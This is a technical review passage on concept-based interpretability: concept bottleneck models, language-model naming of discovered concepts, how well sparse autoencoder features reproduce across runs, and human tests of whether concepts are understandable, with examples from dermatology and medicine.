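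BotCL identified 74.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network of the same type. People would rarely list some of its concepts. In handwritten digits, one concept seemed to respond to a missing stroke that would have closed a circle.

A drawback is that a concept can be useful for the task without standing for a single thing. For example, a concept that covers both stars and crosses can't be accurately named after either shape. Wang and colleagues tested for this on computer-drawn images whose shapes they knew. With 15 concepts, BotCL was 99.8% accurate, but its purity was 0.74, where 1 means that each concept covers only one shape. Plain clustering reached a purity of 0.98, but a classifier that used its clusters was only 74.7% accurate.

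BotCL's values can also encode more than whether a concept is present. Pushing them closer to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy, and Wang and colleagues explain that the values had also encoded information such as how much of the image a concept covered. This resembles the leak through the irregular-border value, except that BotCL's concepts had no stated meaning.

### From a pattern to a name

One concept in De Santis and colleagues' lesion model is called "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Dermatologists know blue-grey ovoid nests as a sign of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. A concept in this model gets its name, and its place in the bottleneck, as follows:

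1. The autoencoder gives one feature a value for every training image. People have already made choices here, including the price of activity and the cut-off for rare features.
2. A program picks ten images that activate the feature most and highlights the regions responsible. It adds ten images that don't activate it, half of them chosen because they resemble the active ones.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, proposes a short description of what the active images share. Its instructions forbid it to use the name of a diagnosis.
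4. A program merges features with nearly identical names, using a threshold that the researchers set.
5. GPT-4.1 judges whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images, looking at 25 at a time.
6. A new concept layer learns from these answers, and a linear classifier learns to diagnose lesions from that layer.

A language model makes both decisions about meaning, in steps 3 and 5. Its naming errors can be hard to notice. GPT-4.1 has presumably learned dermatological terms, so it could give a textbook name to a pattern that only tends to occur in the same lesions as the textbook sign. Some of the names for harmless moles referred to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that the highlighting had slightly altered how the skin around the mole looked, and that GPT-4.1 gave that change too much weight. Schrodi and colleagues also tried automatic naming, with the older GPT-4o.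 Most of the descriptions were good, but many were poor, especially for abstract patterns, so the researchers corrected some by hand and wrote others themselves. It is a separate question whether several people would independently give a pattern the same name.

Step 6 changes what the concept is. De Santis and colleagues treat a feature's name as only a hypothesis about what the feature does, so they don't use the feature itself in the bottleneck. The concept's final value comes from a new layer trained to predict GPT-4.1's yes-or-no answers about "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". If GPT-4.1 misnamed the original pattern, the new layer will learn to detect what the name describes, and the pattern the classifier used may be lost. After this step, the concept is close to one from a machine-written list, even though it began as a pattern in the classifier.

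GPT-4.1's labels are far from perfect. On a collection of bird photographs, they matched human labels 69% of the time when it judged 25 photographs at once and 74% when it judged them one at a time. The human labels are noisy too, since each came from one non-expert. For the largest collection in the study, judging images one at a time would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250.

Even so, interventions can work on concepts named this way. For one lesion, the model wrongly detected the nests and diagnosed a basal cell carcinoma. Setting the nest concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

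### Building a bottleneck from discovered concepts

De Santis and colleagues' bottleneck is a new model, separate from the classifier that supplied its concepts. They compared bottlenecks in which about five concepts, on average, accounted for at least 95% of the total contributions to a class score. Under that limit, their bottleneck classified 72.8% of lesions correctly, compared with 79.4% for the original classifier, so the two must disagree on at least 6.6% of the lesions. An explanation that is faithful to the bottleneck may therefore misdescribe the original classifier.

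Schrodi and colleagues stay closer to the original classifier by keeping the discovered patterns themselves. They use CRAFT to extract 3,000 concepts from a classifier of ordinary photographs, then measure how closely the classifier's activity for an image lines up with each concept (cosine similarity). They keep only the 42 highest values for each image, and a linear classifier predicts the image's class from those. Its accuracy is 79.3%, compared with 80.9% for the original classifier.

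The researchers also checked that the values respond to the right parts of the image. When they removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the value for the saw-blade concept fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25. This is good evidence that the value depends on the blade, though something else in the picture must account for the remaining 0.25. The weights are harder to interpret, because how important a concept looks depends partly on a training choice. Early versions relied too heavily on a single concept, so the researchers randomly switched concepts off during training to spread the decision over more of them.

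Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, start from CLIP, a vision-language model that places pictures and phrases in a common space. An earlier method, *Discover-then-Name* (2024), had trained an autoencoder on CLIP's image features and named each concept by comparing it with CLIP's features for a large vocabulary. Gong and colleagues also train an autoencoder, but they have a language model describe the top images for each feature and summarise the descriptions as candidate concepts. The language model then scores the candidates, and those with low scores drop out. From the rest, an algorithm picks a group whose phrases can together rebuild the image features *I* as accurately as possible:

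I ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_mc_m

Here *c* is CLIP's representation of a phrase and *w* is its amount in the image, with most amounts set to zero. The method discards whatever the sum doesn't capture, and a linear classifier uses the sum to classify the image.

Gong and colleagues tell the language model to give low scores to shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. This makes sense for building a better model, but not for auditing the original. If a skin classifier relied on surgical ink, the autoencoder might find the ink as a concept, but the filter would remove it before any dermatologist saw it.

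The accuracy gain from discovering concepts is also unclear for skin lesions. Gong and colleagues' method averaged 87.0% accuracy over 11 image collections, compared with 85.7% for LaBo, which uses a list of concepts from a language model. But on the one skin collection, both scored 81.39%.

Most of these bottlenecks have too many concepts for an expert to review. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the concepts that a task needs. They train an ordinary classifier as a "teacher" and build the bottleneck one concept at a time. In each round, the algorithm finds the images where the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, identifies the regions that only the teacher uses, and adds the concept that best explains the remaining difference. The concepts are named last, when there are only a few dozen of them. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check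 the proposed names and also look for well-named concepts that the model uses for the wrong reason.

### Lists written by a language model

A language model can also write the list before anyone looks inside a classifier. In the label-free concept bottleneck models that Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, GPT-3 describes what is typical of each class. CLIP then estimates how well each phrase fits each training image, and a concept layer learns to reproduce those estimates. No person has to label anything, so using a list of thousands of concepts takes little human effort.

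Every entry already has a name, but many can't be checked in an image. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found entries such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". In Schrodi and colleagues' examples, explanations for a picture of a car included "chauffeur", "wealthy person" and "wedding". An expert would have to mark these as absent, or at least not visible, even when the model gave them high values. Those values must come from something else in the image that goes with the concept, such as a long black car.

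A model can even be accurate with a meaningless list. De Santis and colleagues tested VLG-CBM, a method that uses an object detector to label concepts from a language model's list. The detector looks for each concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. When they replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model was still almost as accurate as the original classifier and needed only one or two concepts per prediction. If "bird pizza" can be labelled as present only in photographs of one species, learning to detect it is nearly the same as learning to recognise the species. When they had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts.

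### Lists that change

In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, Liu, Zhang and Gu fix half of the concepts in advance and learn the rest during training. The fixed concepts are phrases from GPT-3.5. The others start as random vectors in CLIP's shared space for images and text, and training adjusts them to capture what the phrases miss. A small language model then translates each learned vector into words.

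The learned concepts make the model more accurate. With ten concepts per class, average accuracy over ten image collections was 84.3% with only fixed phrases and 87.1% with only learned concepts. But the learned concepts' names often don't fit the image, and neither do the fixed phrases. In a lenient test, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o bird photographs with each model's top five concepts and asked whether each concept had any relationship at all to the photograph. GPT-4o answered yes for 46% of the learned concepts and for 47% to 49% of the fixed ones, depending on how the researchers had selected the phrases.

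In another test, they trained the vectors for accuracy alone, without the extra terms that keep them close to meaningful phrases. Almost none of the resulting names were related to the photograph, yet the model was as accurate as before (84.6% compared with 84.5%). A learned vector can therefore be useful without having a describable meaning, and the translator will still produce a name for it.

Some of the published names are wrong. The concepts for the Laysan albatross include "largest albatross species" and "lays 4-6 white eggs". An ornithologist could reject both without seeing the photograph or the model, because the wandering albatross is larger and albatrosses lay one egg at a time.

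Liu and colleagues' list stops changing when training ends. If a hospital kept adding concepts to a model in use, old explanations could change even if nobody edited the old concepts. In the invented lesion model, an atypical pigment network had the value 0.9 and the weight +3.0, and the melanoma probability was 0.71. Suppose the hospital adds "ulceration" and retrains the decision function. Ulceration and atypical pigment networks often occur together in the new data, so the weight of "atypical pigment network" falls to +1.8. For the same lesion, which has no ulceration, the probability is now 0.46, and the output changes from "melanoma" to "benign". The name, definition and value of "atypical pigment network" have not changed. A dermatologist who had checked that line of the explanation would have to check its effect on the decision again.

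Average accuracy is too coarse to reveal such changes. Schrodi and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest small changes to the weights of their finished model. One change corrected the model's classification of a sea turtle as a volcano. Accuracy on the test images was 79.322% both before and after the change, which suggests that overall performance held up but doesn't show which other explanations changed. To find out, a hospital would need to keep a record of each version and run the same set of cases through the old and new models.

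### What a fixed list can do

Concept discovery can reveal new knowledge as well as shortcuts like the basketball jerseys. De Santis and colleagues cite a study in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. In bowel cancer, an algorithm found a pattern of tumour cells next to fat, which pathologists have since learned to recognise.

A fixed list lets experts define and label concepts before anyone sees what the model does. The dermatologists who chose SkinCon's 48 terms couldn't adjust the meaning of "plaque" to suit a classifier. Someone who names a pattern afterwards can choose a name to fit what the model found. If the pattern's top images show both surgical ink and dark blotches, "irregular pigmentation" sounds medically sensible but hides the fact that the model may be responding to ink.

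A fixed list can also show that a model ignores something important. For example, a dermatologist can have someone test directly whether a classifier responds to a blue-whitish veil. The veil's absence from a discovered list is weaker evidence that the classifier ignores it, because the discovery algorithm may have merged the veil with another pattern, dropped it as too rare, or given it a different name.

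Discovered concepts can get some of the same protection if experts write a definition from one set of images and then label new images without seeing the model's values. This would be a large but manageable job for De Santis and colleagues' 73 lesion concepts, but Schrodi and colleagues' model has 3,000 concepts, and each would need its own definition and new set of labels.

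## Does the same method yield the same concepts twice?

Writing definitions for 73 or 3,000 discovered concepts is a lot of work, and much of it is wasted if the next run of the algorithm finds different concepts. A new run may reproduce the direction that a method extracts from the model, the name of that direction, or the explanation for a single case, but reproducing one does not guarantee reproducing the others.

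Ramaswamy and colleagues used NetDissect to name the same 123 neurons in a trained scene classifier twice, each time with a different image collection. NetDissect names a neuron after the labelled concept that best matches what activates it. The two runs gave 60 of the neurons very different names. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other. The difference usually can't be explained by a neuron responding to both concepts, because the name from the other collection scored too low.

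The opposite happened with their concept activation vectors, which had the same names in both collections but were nearly at right angles to each other. An explanation can also change while the direction and the name stay the same. In the invented lesion model, adding "ulceration" reduced the contribution of an unchanged "atypical pigment network" and changed the output from "melanoma" to "benign".

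An explanation can even stay the same when the direction for a concept changes between runs. Suppose the value for "atypical pigment network" follows the thickness of the lines in one run and their spacing in the next. The two explanations would read the same for a lesion where both are uneven. A dermatologist would notice the difference only on a lesion with uneven thickness and even spacing.

### Matching two runs

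Each run lists its concepts in an arbitrary order, so an analyst first has to work out which ones correspond. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose two runs of the same method on a skin classifier find five concepts each, and a dermatologist has named those from the first run. The similarity values are made up for this example.

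| First run | Second run: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atypical network | 0.10 | **0.92** | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Blue-whitish veil | **0.88** | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | **0.40** |
| Ruler marks | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 | **0.81** | 0.12 |
| Hairs | 0.15 | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, shown in bold. It must pair every concept, so it also pairs the remaining concepts that have little in common. The analyst therefore sets a similarity threshold, usually 0.7. Three of the five pairs pass it, so the second run found 60% of the concepts again.

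Concept 2 is already matched to "atypical network", but the second run may have merged that concept with "irregular streaks". If each concept could match its nearest neighbour, "irregular streaks" would also match concept 2, at 0.75, and the share would be 80%.

The threshold of 0.7 is a convention. Two random directions in a layer with 512 numbers have an average cosine of about 0.04, ignoring the sign, so 0.7 is far above chance. But it still allows matched directions to be up to about 46 degrees apart. With a threshold of 0.9, only one concept in the example would have counted as found again.

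### Another random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched features between the autoencoders once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

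In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with 32,768 features shared 42% of them. In the larger Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Across nine training runs on the small model, each with a different seed, about 35% of the features in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Features found in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some features without a close match in another run also looked convincing. One was described as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who checked only the first run would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

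Results vary so much between set-ups that a percentage from one autoencoder is a poor guide to another. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used an even smaller model, Pythia 70M. When 64 features could be active at once, 64% of the features reappeared in both of two other runs. When 256 could be active, only 3% did, partly because most features had stopped responding to anything. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied the same layer of the same model with twice as many features, and fewer than 10% had a close match in another run. Differences in size and training presumably explain the gap.

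The matches do seem meaningful. Lim and colleagues checked whether paired features were active on the same words and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

Two autoencoders can have similar reconstruction quality and still learn different concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. In one type of autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, training on 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) gave nearly the same reconstruction quality as training on 500 million, but only 29% of the features had a close match in the larger run. With 5 million tokens, 2% did. In another type, a feature for medical words was paired with a feature for mathematical expressions and code, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

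These shares may be even lower for fully independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched features have the same position number in both autoencoders. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of features, so the runs probably started from the same random weights.

### Making concepts return

Most of this evidence comes from language models, but image models have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared four runs of an autoencoder on image classifiers and other vision models. In their illustration, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no good match in another, where the closest concept had a similarity of 0.58. A concept that is important for a decision in one run may therefore not appear in another.

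Their remedy is to keep concepts close to activity that real images produce. They first group the activity from the training images into 32,000 clusters. Each concept vector then has to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, plus a small correction:

D = WC + Λ

The rows of *C* are the centres, and the rows of *D* are the concepts. The weights in *W* can't be negative, and each concept's weights add up to 1. *Λ* is the correction, and the researchers limit its size. An ordinary autoencoder can place a concept anywhere, including in directions that no image produces.

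For DINOv2, a general vision model, the archetypal autoencoder raised stability (the average cosine after one-to-one matching) from 0.54 to 0.93, while the share of variation explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. An older factorisation method was about as stable but explained only 67%. The archetypal autoencoder was also better at recovering known objects from artificial collages, with 94% accuracy compared with 81%, so its concepts seem to be accurate as well as repeatable.

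Two details make the stability figures harder to interpret. An average around 0.5 could mean that roughly half of the concepts return and half are new, as Fel and colleagues suggest, or that every concept returns with a score of 0.5, in which case none would pass the usual threshold. In the published pseudocode, each concept starts at one of the cluster centres. If all four runs used the same centres, they also started with the same concepts, which may explain part of the improvement.

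For language models, how often the same features reappear depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and measured how often each feature reappeared. They also compared several types of autoencoder, each with 16,384 features. In the table, a stable feature reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and an unstable one in at most 5%.

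| Type of autoencoder | Active features | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK (keeps the 64 largest values) | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one model for several limits) | 64 | 87.6% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a cut-off for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3% |
| ReLU with a price on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |

The lesion model with 73 concepts uses the last type, whose loss penalizes activity with weight λ. Its concepts may therefore return more often than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest, but confirming this would require a second training run. The greater stability of this type comes with worse reconstruction. Longer training makes TopK autoencoders more stable, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

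Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs, kept the ones that recurred most often and briefly trained a new autoencoder from them. It explained almost as much variation as an ordinary one, so this method avoids most of the loss in reconstruction, but it requires training all the source autoencoders first.

Jedryszek and Crook tried the simpler method of penalising large weights. Among features still in use, the share that returned under a strict criterion rose from less than 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the features died during training, leaving about 1,700 of 16,384. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that starting with a smaller autoencoder would have much the same effect.

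Lim and colleagues tested whether statistics from one run can predict which features will return in other runs. Six simple statistics did so with an AUC of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. The best single predictor was how close a feature lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. Crowded features returned more often than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers. These predictions could help an expert decide which concepts to review first. But the test excluded features that returned in only one of the two other runs, which are probably the hardest to predict.

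### Split concepts and arbitrary exceptions

Even a feature that appears every time the method is run may cover only part of its concept. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small autoencoder has several in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature for words that start with a capital "L" and another for words that start with a lowercase "l". This split is harmless if the person checking the features knows about both.

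Larger autoencoders also combine concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can represent them with six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. In GPT-2, a feature for "Einstein" was broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Whether an expert reviews "Einstein" or "scientist" therefore depends partly on how many features the analyst chose.

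Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that responded to most words starting with "S" but not to "short". Another feature, which seemed to stand only for the word "short", had taken over the information that the word starts with "S". Switching off this second feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but it no longer had much effect if the researchers first removed the part of the feature that represented "starts with S".

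The penalty on activity encourages absorption. Let *s* be the pattern for "starts with S" and *w* the pattern for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activity for "short" is *s + w*. Two features, each with the value 1, rebuild it with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature with the pattern (*s + w*)/√2 and the value √2 rebuilds it equally well with a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore lowers its penalty by silencing "starts with S" whenever the more specific feature is active. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data didn't reliably reduce it.

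The same thing could happen with skin lesions, because every atypical pigment network is also a pigment network. A "pigment network" feature might activate on typical networks but not on atypical ones, which would activate a different feature instead. A dermatologist who looked at the images that activate the first feature most would find a network in every one and approve the name, without seeing the atypical networks it misses. The second feature would look fine too, since its images would all show atypical networks. To find the gap, she would have to start from images that experts have labelled "pigment network", find those that don't activate the first feature, and check which other features are active there.

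### Different images, and too many concepts

Explanations that use predefined concepts can change with the labelled images, even though the concepts' names are fixed. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a formula that reproduced a scene classifier's predictions from labelled concepts. For the same classifier, the explanation for "hockey arena" was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one image collection, and plaything and road with the other. They recommend using labelled images that resemble the ones the classifier learned from.

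They also found that many concepts are harder for a model to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. The median score for how well a simple detector ranked the right images first was 7.6% for a standard set of concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than a bathroom. This makes it doubtful that the classifier first recognises the fittings and then infers the room, but it may still use some of them, since even a poorly detected toilet is a clue.

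Long lists are also hard for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to find concepts in images. The workers recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when the list had 8 entries and 57% when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts, but existing methods use hundreds or thousands. A short list is easier to recheck after each run, but it will change if the most important concepts differ between runs.

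Relations between concepts are unstable too. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) compared each concept's nearest neighbours in different runs. If the three nearest neighbours of "grey wings" are "grey tail", "grey back" and "grey breast" in one run, and only "grey tail" is among the three nearest in the next, the overlap is one third. For bird photographs and computer-drawn shapes, the average overlap across all concepts was low for TCAV's vectors and for concept embedding models, which are bottlenecks that store each concept as a list of numbers. It was also low after small changes to the images.

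In a simpler test with handwritten digits, every digit had its own colour, so the nearest concept to each digit should have been its colour, and vice versa. Concept embedding models got this wrong for 13% of concepts on average, while TCAV got every pair right. TCAV's result may not be better, because its vectors may just be entangled, like those for "red" and "triangle". Relations between concepts that change with the seed are still a problem. Raman and colleagues want to use such relations to fill in uncertain concepts after an expert has corrected others, so the same correction could have different effects in two versions of a model.

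### Artefacts, or other descriptions of the same activity?

A concept that does not reappear when the method is run again may be an artefact of one training run. The best evidence comes from a control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well, so a feature can have a convincing description even when the model has learned nothing. In the trained GPT-2, unstable features were rarely active, and removing them did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

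Two runs may also find different concepts because several sets of concepts describe the same activity equally well. Suppose one run finds the concepts (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the next finds (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅔, −⅓). No concept in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any concept in the other, so by the usual threshold the second run found none of the first run's concepts. Yet any pattern that can be built from one set can be built from the other, as long as negative amounts are allowed.

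Sparse autoencoders don't allow negative amounts, which leaves less freedom, but Gerasimov and colleagues showed that the problem still occurs. They made artificial activity from 100 known patterns, 20 of which lay in the same plane. Autoencoders with different seeds nearly always recovered the other 80, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs still tended to find the shared plane. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of the activity, though their individual directions differed.

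That region would not be so similar if the unstable features were pure noise, so the second reading probably explains much of the instability in trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists.

A dermatologist who approved the five concepts from the first run would have approved "irregular streaks" and "hairs", which did not return in the second. If these two are artefacts, she should withdraw her approval, however well the names fit the images. If the second run is another valid description, her approval still holds for the first run, but she can't conclude that the classifier has a separate concept of streaks. A colleague who approved the second run's list might find no such concept, without either of them being wrong. They would do better to judge the streaks and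 the network together, since both resemble concept 2.

In either case, her approval applies only to one saved run. After a new run, she could extend it to the three matched concepts once she had checked them on new images, but the other two would need new names and a new review. If the lesion model's 73 concepts matched across runs at the 30% rate found in Llama 3 8B, about 22 approvals would carry over and 51 concepts would need a new review.

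## Can people tell what a discovered concept means?

Each of those 51 reviews would begin with someone naming a concept from the cases on which it is most active. But people can find a pattern in almost any handful of cases. Even features from a GPT-2 that had learned nothing could get convincing descriptions. Before a name counts as evidence, someone has to test whether other people can learn anything from it about what the concept responds to.

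### Four tests for one feature

The skin classifier discussed earlier has a feature whose top photographs show both surgical ink and dark blotches. A dermatologist could encounter this feature in any of four tests.

| Test | Sample item | Result of guessing | Can the answer be wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder | Three photographs activate the feature and one does not. Which one does not belong? | 25% correct | Yes |
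| Description | Write down what these eight photographs share. Does a colleague's description match? | Depends on how alike descriptions of different features are | Only the match can fail |
| Prediction | The description is "irregular pigmentation". Will the feature be active on this new photograph? | 50% correct, if half of the photographs activate it | Yes |
| Rating | How coherent are these eight photographs, from 1 to 5? | No correct answer to guess | No |

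The intruder test comes from research on topic models, programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Jonathan Chang and colleagues showed people the five most typical words of a topic and one word from elsewhere, the intruder, in random order. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", "apple" is easy to spot. When a topic has no clear theme, people can only guess, and they find the intruder one time in six. Ghorbani and colleagues later used the same idea for pieces of images.

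The description test has no fixed chance level, because two people who both write "skin lesion" will match on any feature. A fair baseline is how often descriptions of *different* features match. A third person could instead read one dermatologist's description of a feature and pick the second dermatologist's description of the same feature from four options, which brings the chance level back to 25%.

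A rating only records an impression, so if a dermatologist gives the eight photographs a 4, the classifier's behavior can't show she was wrong.

The tests also differ in whether they would reveal that the feature responds to ink. If the intruder is a pale lesion without ink, dermatologists will find it whether they think the feature responds to ink or to blotches. Two dermatologists who have learned to ignore pen marks may both write "irregular pigmentation" and agree on a wrong name. The prediction test can expose the mistake only if the new photographs include evenly coloured lesions with ink or blotchy lesions without it.

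### Spotting the intruder without naming the rest

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, ran a large intruder test on concepts from text classifiers. Their method, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts while it learns to classify texts such as film reviews, and highlights the words behind each concept. They compared it with three older methods on seven text collections. Forty-two workers from the survey platform Prolific judged the concepts, looking at four highlighted texts at a time.

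Workers found the intruder in 70% to 90% of items for ECO-Concept, depending on the collection, and in 35% to 85% for the older methods. Each percentage comes from only 60 answers, three for each of 20 concepts. On news from Twitter, ECO-Concept beat the best older method by one answer (87% against 85%). The lowest result, 35%, is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The workers could often find the intruder even when the other three texts seemed to have no common meaning. GPT-4o had tried to summarise every concept, with the option of answering that it found no relation between the highlighted words. The table shows the results for film reviews. The middle column shows the expected accuracy if workers always found the intruder for the meaningful concepts and guessed on the others.

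| Method | Concepts with a recognisable meaning | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECO-Concept | 65% | 74% | 90% |
| Cockatiel | 35% | 51% | 83% |
| Concept-Shap | 40% | 55% | 63% |
| ProtoTEx | 25% | 44% | 68% |

Workers did better than expected for all four methods, although the gap for Concept-Shap could be due to chance. Either they saw meanings that GPT-4o missed, or they used something simpler to find the intruder. For example, a complaint is easy to spot among three highlighted passages of praise, even if the three share nothing more specific. Passing the intruder test shows that the examples have something in common, but not that people know what the concept is.

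### Agreeing on an impression

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three people rate 200 concepts from the small language model Pythia 70M. Half were single neurons and half were features from a sparse autoencoder. For each concept, the raters saw ten sentences with its activity marked, the 20 words or word parts that affected it most, and the 20 that the model favoured when the concept was switched on. They scored the concept's readability from 1 to 5, once for the input side and once for the output side. The paper calls the raters experts, but they were people from the researchers' own institution with a high-school level of English.

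In Li and colleagues' study, the average rank correlation between two raters (Kendall's tau) was 0.77 for inputs and 0.75 for outputs. Agreement was much higher than in Chouman and colleagues' study, where nine people's ratings of explanations agreed barely better than chance. One likely reason is that the concepts in Li and colleagues' sample differed a lot in quality, which made them easier to rank consistently. A good one responded to "north", "west" and "east", while a bad one responded to "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician". Another is that the raters had instructions to look for a shared topic, grammatical role or word form, which gave them a common standard.

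The raters may still have disagreed about what the concepts meant. The words for the "north" concept also included "dorsal", an anatomical term for the back of the body. One rater might read the concept as compass points and another as directions of any kind. Both could give it a 5, but they would disagree about whether it covers "ventral".

Sun and colleagues also asked the workers to rate the concepts for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility, and ECO-Concept scored highest on all four. But the workers saw a written summary next to each concept's three strongest examples, so their ratings may partly reflect how sensible the summary sounded. Similarly, SkinCon's second dermatologist saw the labels she was checking, which may have influenced her judgment.

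People can even become less confident as they become more accurate, so measuring only confidence can make helpful explanations look harmful. In another of Sun and colleagues' experiments, 24 workers guessed how a classifier had sorted news articles. Explanations from Concept-Shap raised the workers' accuracy from 71% to 78%, while their average confidence fell from 4.44 to 3.80.

In this guessing experiment, workers predicted the classifier's answer using explanations that showed how much each concept contributed to each possible answer. A worker could guess correctly by comparing the contributions, without understanding any of the concepts. So although the experiment resembles the prediction test, it doesn't test whether people can tell what the concepts mean.

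### Five doctors and 30 passages

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), of the French health company Doctolib, asked medical experts to predict the activity of the concepts themselves. The systems in the study find medical passages to answer a question. In the main example, a model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as at most 64 active features out of 3,072. The system then ranks first the passages whose active features most resemble those of the question.

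MedGemma, a small medical language model, described the features. For each feature, it read the five passages and five questions that activated the feature most, and two passages that did not activate it. It then wrote a topic, a short description and some keywords. For example, it gave feature 2177 the topic "bone" and a description that mentions bone tissue, regeneration, remodelling and cells.

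The test with experts went as follows:

1. The researchers took the 60 features with the best automatic interpretability scores and drew 30 of them at random.
2. They chose 15 passages on which the feature was active and 15 on which it was not.
3. Five medical experts read each description with its passage and judged whether the feature would be active, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes").
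4. The researchers averaged the five answers and compared the averages with the feature's actual activity.

The averages had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual activity and an AUC of 0.92. They classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, with three misses and no false alarms. Someone who guessed would get 15 right on average, and 27 or more about four times in a million. Doctors can clearly learn something from these descriptions about when the features are active.

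However, the result applies to features that scored unusually well. In the main example, MedGemma could score 2,379 features, so if the 60 came from that group, they were the best 2.5%. The score measures how well a language model predicts a feature's activity from its description, so the researchers chose features that had already done well on nearly the same test, then found that doctors could do it too. Doctors might do much worse on typical features.

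The test also had only 30 items. With 27 correct, the true accuracy for features like these could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 98%. Each feature was tested on only one passage, and a guess would be right half the time, so the test can't establish that any particular description is accurate. To check whether "bone" is a good name for feature 2177, a doctor would need many passages for that feature.

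Averaging hides how well each expert did and how often they disagreed. If each expert is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time only if each expert is too. The published result of 27 out of 30 fits both cases, but a doctor who reads an explanation alone would be wrong on one passage in four in the first case and one in ten in the second.

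The clinicians who took the test work with Doctolib, so they were not fully independent, but this matters less for a test with right answers than for ratings. Bouchacourt and Brison call the evaluation small and suggest a larger one.

### Names that fit only the strongest examples

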